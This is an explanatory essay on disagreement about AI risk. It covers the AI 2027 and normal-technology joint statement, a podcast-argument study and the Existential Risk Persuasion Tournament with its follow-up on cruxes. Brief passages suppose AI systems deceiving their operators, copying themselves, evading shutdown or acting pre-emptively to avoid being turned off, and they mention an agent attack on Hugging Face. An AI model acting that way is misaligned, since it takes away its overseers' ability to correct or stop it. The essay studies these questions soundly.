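The joint statement grew out of a workshop, a more cooperative format than a debate. *AI 2027* describes a rapid transformation driven by AI that automates AI research, while *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity or the internet. Both appeared in April 2025, and in *Live Debate* MacKenzie announced a public debate between their authors for the following month. In July, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted the statement based on conversations with both sides, and the authors rewrote it until it represented their views.

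When Kapoor and colleagues published it on 12 November 2025, they listed 11 points of agreement:

- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology that industries adopt gradually.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next decade.
- AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
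- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people want, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and whistleblowers need better protection.
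- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid self-improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Some of this agreement is less impressive than it looks. The second point follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI, since a machine that can do virtually everything people can do would hardly be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if such a machine arrives within the decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. *AI 2027* qualifies the first point, holding that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

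The statement also leaves the main disagreements in place. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can produce strong AGI just by scaling up its models, because the systems will need slow feedback from the real world. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. They also consider alignment essential, because they expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think those methods will help manage the risk. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists further claims that the *AI 2027* side rejects, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Of all these disagreements, only the one about whether superintelligence is meaningless could be a dispute over words.

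Agreement between rival camps doesn't make a forecast correct. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eight months after the statement came out. The attack supports the shared view that people should not trust AI systems to be aligned, but it fits less well with the expectation that AI would mostly remain a tool until strong AGI. The two camps' predictions for the next few years are so similar that ordinary events in that period will do little to show which camp is right. They say they are working on measurements that could distinguish the futures they predict earlier.

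In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, and explain why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The joint statement separates what both sides can accept from what they can't, without offering a middle ground or requiring anyone to move towards a compromise date.

### Disagreeing about today's systems

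*The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, by Koch, Paaßen and Herbert, describes a workshop at Bielefeld University that brought together computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists, mathematicians and social scientists. A recurring concern there was that the scientific community does not agree even on what present AI systems can and cannot do.

The organisers suggest that researchers worry about opposite mistakes. Some fear that people will overestimate AI and, for example, replace staff with systems that can't do the work. Others fear that people will underestimate it and overlook a dangerous ability. The first group will naturally pay more attention to failures and the second to surprising successes. When one group says that a system "can't reason" and the other says that it can, they may be describing the same test results. They could find out by avoiding the word "reason" and asking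 how often the system solves a given kind of problem. They might still disagree about which mistake would be worse, which depends on values as well as evidence.

The participants did agree that consciousness and ability are different things, and that whether AI is conscious has little effect on how dangerous it is. They also appeared to agree that most risks depend on how people use a system as well as on its technology. The organisers saw signs of agreement that developers should not keep building much larger general models until they have convincing safety methods. Their report is a short summary without a vote or a survey, so it doesn't show how many participants held each view.

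### Mapping arguments from podcast interviews

A few conversations can't show how often people talk past each other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many well-known figures in AI. They first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

They used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's effects and then to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models worked separately at each step, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also added premises that a guest seemed to assume but didn't state. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests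 left about 40% of their definitions and values unstated, but fewer than one in ten of their factual claims.

The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including arguments from people who had never met. They counted a pair as disagreeing only if a single person could not hold both conclusions. On extinction, 82% of the pairs disagreed by this standard, compared with only 37% on employment and 26% on relationships between people and AI. In most of the pairs on those last two topics, then, the optimist and the pessimist could both have been right.

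For the pairs that disagreed, the models identified root disagreements, which would remain even if the others were resolved. The table shows what share of these root disagreements concerned each type of claim. The figures in brackets show what share of the premises were of that type, which is also the share of disagreements that would concern it if people were equally likely to disagree about every premise.

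| Type of claim | Extinction | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

The 33% for values in the last column is a share of all disagreements, not only the root ones. The debate in that column is small, so chance could explain why values came up more often than expected. The results for extinction are firmer. Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so of root disagreements about extinction, which suggests that verbal disputes are a minor part of that debate.

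A comparison of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the method. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of improvement. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The models found that their seven disagreements had only three roots: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant when a single failure could be final. If the two settled the first question, their analogies would no longer conflict.

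Opponents can also fail to address each other's arguments because there are so many stories about how AI could lead to extinction or avoid it. Koçak and colleagues catalogued 38 causal mechanisms on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side. A guest who argues that AI will have no drive to dominate has not answered a guest who fears that technology will outpace human oversight.

The study has serious limits. One host chose the guests, who are often technologists. People might also clarify or concede points if they met. The pairing gives more weight to people who drew many separate conclusions. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they had already checked an earlier version on the same summaries. Because they worked from summaries the models had written, they could not catch errors made in summarising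 the interviews. For the later steps, including sorting disagreements into types, the main published check is how often the models agreed with each other.

For disputes between disciplines, the method's most important limitation is that it does not separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about extinction because they make no testable predictions. Yudkowsky thinks the critical moment comes when a system can deceive the people who run it, and a reassuring test result would then mean little. The method has no category for this difference in their standards of argument. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work treat such disagreements separately.

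### What helps people understand each other

People can cooperate without meaning the same thing by their words. The historian Peter Galison showed this in *Image and Logic* (1997), which describes how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders worked together in physics. He compared them to peoples who speak different languages but develop a simple common one that is good enough for trade, even if they value the goods for different reasons. Galison called these settings trading zones.

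METR's measure of task length plays a similar role in discussions of AI. A computer scientist may use it to track progress, and an economist may use it to ask which jobs firms could automate, without either having to accept the other's theory. The definition of strong AGI served the same purpose in the joint statement. A shared measure lets people exchange results, but the economist may still not understand why the computer scientist finds those results frightening.

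To avoid talking past each other, researchers from different disciplines need what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a subject fluently with specialists without being able to do their work. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he tested himself by answering questions about the subject alongside a physicist. Nine researchers in the field then tried to tell from the written answers which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

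This was a small test of one unusually experienced outsider, but it would be easy to adapt. An economist could write the case for an AI catastrophe, and a computer scientist could write the economist's case for doubt. If readers from the other discipline could pick out the imitation, its writer would know that it had missed something. The joint statement came from a similar process, in which its writers corrected Carlini's draft until it represented their views. The Munk Debate gave its speakers no such reason to describe their opponents' views accurately.

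The Toolbox dialogue method is meant to bring out researchers' assumptions in a few hours. Philosophers and scientists at the University of Idaho developed it in the 2000s for research teams whose members come from different disciplines. Each member rates how strongly they agree with statements about research, such as that it must test a hypothesis. The team then discusses the statements, and everyone rates them again. The discussion often reveals differences in how members interpret the statements, as well as in whether they agree with them.

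Most of the evidence for the method comes from its developers and from questionnaires. Participants generally say they became more aware of their colleagues' assumptions. This awareness is useful, but participants are judging their own understanding, and people can understand each other better without agreeing more. A group discussing AI risk could start with the statement "Nobody should act on a danger that no experiment has shown." Andreessen and Yudkowsky would presumably give it opposite ratings, and they could then discuss that difference instead of swapping examples that only one of them counts as evidence.

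## What happened when experts and forecasters were rewarded for persuading each other

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to estimate the main risks to humanity. Its organisers paid participants for arguing well, hoping that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to estimates both groups could accept. The groups finished nearly as far apart as they had started, and they disagreed most about AI.

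### How the tournament worked

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, ran the tournament with the economist Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute. They knew that existential risk was a poor fit for an ordinary forecasting contest, in which people soon learn whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on these risks comes slowly, and that near-term events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find.

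The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with the institute, reverses these numbers, but its results table counts 88 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change, and 15 studied long-run risks in general.

The economist Matt Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

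1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams, and its members could revise one last time.

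Every participant estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants wrote more than five million words to explain their answers.

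The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing it to fewer than 5,000 people. One team pointed out that about 10,000 people may live without contact with the outside world, so an AI could destroy civilisation without meeting this definition of extinction.

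Neither definition covers disempowerment, which AI Impacts includes in its survey question, so the tournament's estimates are not comparable with that survey's.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward people, so they used several kinds of payment. They promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) mentions bonuses for people who were both persuasive and accurate. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction".

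Reciprocal scoring did not penalise people for keeping their own estimates. Someone who thought extinction was 50% likely could still score well by correctly predicting that most others would say about 1%. The payments gave people a reason to understand their opponents and to persuade them, but much less reason to change their own minds.

### What the groups estimated

These are the final median estimates for AI, as Hadshar reports them. The experts here are the AI experts, of whom about 30 answered.

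| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 differ by only 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' odds are eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the experts' estimate is one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' is one in a million, which makes the experts' figure 200 times as high. That ratio may not mean much, since few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between such small probabilities.

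The next table compares AI with other causes of extinction by 2100, using figures Karger gave in the interview. For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could hunt down survivors.

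The organisers asked about the deadliest pandemics only in a separate survey after the tournament, because their funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous information. In that survey, superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1.8% and the chance of extinction from disease at about 0.01%.

The working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes "minimal convergence" during the tournament. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views. The organisers could not measure convergence on the shorter-range questions because too few people had answered them at both the beginning and the end.

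The arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made little difference either. Alexander reports that when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts. Metaculus users, by contrast, raised their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% in summer 2023.

The groups agreed more about where extra resources should go. When the organisers asked how to divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they were asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

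### Base rates and mechanisms

One explanation for the gap is that superforecasters start from base rates, while experts reason about how a catastrophe would happen. The written arguments partly support this. People with low estimates said that AI enthusiasts had often missed their own predicted dates, and that the internet had raised GDP less than its promoters expected. People with high estimates described mechanisms, including engineered viruses, attacks on supply chains, and an AI that acts first to prevent people from shutting it down.

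Sceptics argued about mechanisms too, so the division was not strict. They said that killing people in remote places would take an AI a lot of effort and gain it almost nothing. One team compared these people to raccoons, which a hostile AI would also have no reason to exterminate.

Karger finds it significant that experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes of extinction, for which there are millions of years of data. If the experts had been gloomier about everything, they would have given a higher estimate of this risk too. Alexander adds that both groups gave similar forecasts of global warming, which scientists have modelled in detail.

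Pandemics fit the explanation less well. The tournament asked about a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Based on past centuries, Alexander puts the chance of a natural plague on that scale at roughly 20% by 2100. Superforecasters said about 4% and experts about 8%, presumably because both groups expected modern medicine to help. The experts' estimate was twice as high even though everyone could consult the same history. Genetically engineered diseases have no such history, yet the figures Clancy reports for them are 4% and 10.25%, a ratio only slightly larger. A shortage of base rates can therefore explain only part of an eightfold gap on AI.

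The groups also expected AI to progress at fairly similar speeds. Experts thought an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, would arrive by 2046, and superforecasters said 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters evidently thought AI could become very capable without transforming the economy nearly as fast as the experts thought it might.

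Some answers from the survey after the tournament help to locate the disagreement. The organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world to a comparable degree. Hadshar reports the medians for those who replied:

| What respondents estimated | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% |
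| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

When both groups assume that AGI will be built, the ratio between their estimates falls from about nine to six. Extending the forecast period by another century lowers it to just over two, mainly because the superforecasters' estimate triples. The comparison is rough, since the later questions did not specify AI as the cause and only 23 AI experts answered them. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon a disaster might follow AGI, which is hard to see in the headline figures for 2100.

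### Who became an expert, and who stayed

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study existential risk than people who find the idea silly, so a panel of specialists may give high estimates whatever the truth is. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate, 51% against 19%, so those who remained may have been unusual even within their fields.

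This doesn't mean the experts were wrong. Some may have entered the field because they had seen good evidence of danger, in which case knowledge and worry would go together. Nuclear experts also put the chance of extinction from their own subject at about seven times the superforecasters' estimate, so the pattern is not unique to people who worry about AI.

Selection could have biased superforecasters in the opposite direction. They earned the title on short-range questions about elections, the price of gold and protests abroad. On such questions, predicting little change is often right. Someone in the habit of doing so would probably be slow to anticipate a break with the past such as an AI catastrophe.

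### Did they argue enough?

The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who worried about AI more than most of his colleagues, thought the debate was too superficial. In an account that Alexander quotes, he says the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. He would rather have spent the time on when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would surpass people. He noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

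Many superforecasters McCluskey met suspected that recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. One doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the superforecaster could imagine a solution, but probably had other doubts that the two never discussed. Other participants later said that they were tired by the time the two groups met and that comment threads were a poor substitute for conversation.

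Alexander had previously estimated a 33% chance of extinction from AI. The tournament's results alone gave him a reason to go much lower, but McCluskey's description of the arguments made him trust those results less, and he settled on 20% to 25%.

Thin debate was probably not the main problem, though, because people who took a more active part did not change their views more than others did. In 2023 the institute ran a follow-up in which 22 participants discussed only AI, at much greater length, and they barely converged either. Better conversations might have produced clearer explanations of the disagreement, but there is little sign that they would have removed it.

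### No feedback on distant questions

In the journal version, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why months of argument changed so little. The result would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesians. It is less puzzling if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions such as forecasts for 2100, which almost certainly won't be settled in time to embarrass them.

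They support this with two observations. People who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run.

Both observations have other possible explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would honestly make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Someone whose friends and colleagues mostly worry about AI could easily overestimate how common that worry is, without searching for confirmation. The lack of feedback probably made it easier for both sides to keep their views, but it does not explain why they disagreed so much to begin with.

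Reciprocal scoring was supposed to make up for the missing feedback. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.24%. If skill at predicting opinions correlates with skill at predicting the future, these results are a reason to favour the lower estimates.

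But only five AI experts were in that top fifth. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. They were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which may explain their advantage.

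### The first answers

Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked the forecasts on 38 short-range questions that had been settled by the middle of that year. The full list has 172 questions, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates.

Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

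| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they were not independent. Treated as a single surprise, with the ratio of the averages as a guide, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 2.5 to 1. If they had been independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1. Either way, the experts better predicted how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but GPT-4 had already cost $63 million in 2023, according to a leaked figure that Alexander cites.

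On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters had, and their forecasts were more accurate only in the field where that change happened.

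Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

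The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts so far and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

This result is limited evidence because luck has a large effect on each person's score when there are only 38 questions, many of them about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. That could hide a real connection. More importantly, the AI questions tested what systems could do, whereas much of the disagreement about extinction was about what would happen afterwards. Superforecasters expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did, which is a good reason to distrust their date for advanced AI. An earlier date would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, but their answers about AGI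 by 2070 suggest that it would still be well below the experts' estimate.

More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Are the probabilities worth having?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that evidence about existential risk must be somewhat speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late. But governments must set priorities, and they do little about some speculative risks, such as alien invasion. A forecast is more trustworthy when it is based on many similar cases or concerns a purely physical system, such as an asteroid whose path astronomers can calculate. An AI catastrophe has no precedent and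 depends on how people behave, so they regard an estimate of its probability as speculation that looks like measurement.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why data don't help much. Analysts can study how often terrorist attacks of various sizes occur and extend the pattern to larger ones, but AI has killed too few people for them to do the same. Even if someone found a trend, it would probably point to a very low chance of extinction, and it would describe present technology instead of the future systems people worry about. The objection therefore applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

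If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will not show which group forecast better either. The experts gave that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Telling the two groups apart would take something like a hundred independent questions of the same sort, and there aren't that many about human extinction. If each event had a 3% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance.

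Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and co-authored the tournament paper, replied for the forecasters in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that probabilities help hold people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Hickman wants policymakers to use probabilities alongside scenarios and other qualitative forecasts.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger also says that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts but usually leave them unstated. Rodriguez observes that someone who calls the risk "high" could mean 2% or 40%. Published estimates with exact definitions let others say whether they are more or less worried, and why. Karger compares such estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have collected since the 1960s.

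Hickman's argument about accountability works well for forecasts about the next few years, and the 2025 check is a good example. It works less well for extinction, because the same check found that near-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust. Karger's argument still holds, since a number can make a belief clear without making it reliable. But inflation forecasters learn every month how wrong they were, which people forecasting extinction cannot do.

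Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster science is good for humanity. He calls them the gold standard for estimating biological risks and thinks critics should have to justify using anything else. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, it is a mistake only for someone who values the distant future enormously. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's results cannot establish whether he is right to do so.

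Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objects that uncertainty about the probabilities weakens both sides' claims. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. Their advice that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates is easier to defend, because it does not require anyone to know which estimate is right.

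Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available. But policymakers need not ask for it as a probability, and Lohn recommends other ways to express uncertainty. Even a plain range of 0.38% to 3% would show a minister that the two groups disagreed, which the average of 1.7% does not. The range would still leave out estimates below the lower median or above the higher one.

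## Finding the questions on which a disagreement turns

The 2022 tournament showed how far apart experts and superforecasters were, but not what would make either group change its mind. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views. They found some, but their own forecasts implied that answering even the best one would close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

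### How to measure a crux

How much a question matters to someone depends on three numbers: the probability they give to a yes, and their estimates of the main risk if the answer is yes and if it is no. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute's report on the project, illustrates this with an invented forecaster called Alice. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that AI systems will be copying themselves and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate of the catastrophe risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%.

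These numbers have to fit together, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% must equal her present estimate of 20%. The answer would move her up by 8 percentage points or down by 4.3, so on average she should expect to move by

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points

The possible rise and the possible fall in her estimate balance when weighted by their probabilities. If they didn't, she should change her estimate now instead of waiting for the answer. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to raising that estimate to 1% or above.

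Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead of plain percentage points, since they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. For a move from an old estimate q to a new estimate p, the measure is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A question's value is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. For Alice this is about 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the question has about 2% of the maximum value. That is close to the percentage for the project's best questions among the people most worried about AI.

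The next step is to ask whether answering a question would bring two people's views closer together. Yael and Blake are aliases for two participants, one worried about AI risk and one sceptical. Both forecast whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 31.5% | 15% | |
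| Risk of catastrophe, estimated now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

A yes would push them further apart and a no would bring them closer. To weight the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues take the midpoint in odds between Yael's and Blake's chances of a yes, which is about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points

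This is one point less than today's gap. The 2024 report gives a slightly larger narrowing, to 21.48 points, because it applies the 5.35% reduction on its logarithmic measure to the gap in points.

The expected gap depends heavily on the weights. With Yael's 31.5%, it is 22.7 points, the same as today. The gap is expected to narrow only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than she does. In general, two people who agree on how likely a yes is cannot expect the answer to narrow their gap in percentage points. A good crux for a pair is therefore a question on which their predictions already differ.

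Rosenberg and colleagues describe two people whose disagreement would almost disappear once they knew whether AI had caused explosive economic growth by 2030. One puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would say 90% if the growth happened and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree about the catastrophe only because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%.

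### The 2023 collaboration

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together how to test or explain their disagreement. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. In the tournament, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted 11 people who would probably put the risk above 10%. They asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for suggestions, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

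The sceptics prepared by reading the case for worrying about AI, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

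They counted two outcomes as an existential catastrophe. One was extinction, and the other was a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. These are the estimates of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
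| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and the ratio of their odds fell from about 330 to 210. But little of this was due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a lesson from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell, which took it further from the concerned group's.

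The sceptics doubted that an AI could kill people in the most remote places, but this was not the main source of the disagreement. When the organisers asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

The groups did not simply misunderstand each other, either. In a survey at the end, each could list most of the other side's main arguments. The 2024 report's summary calls this and the long hours of discussion "moderate evidence" that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement, while its conclusion calls the evidence "strong". "Moderate" seems the better description. As one reader noted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project for the Effective Altruism Forum, the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its first argument,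 that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Three of the 11 concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle refers to the "limits of adversarial collaboration", whereas a year earlier they had written of its "potential and pitfalls".

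### The strongest questions before 2030

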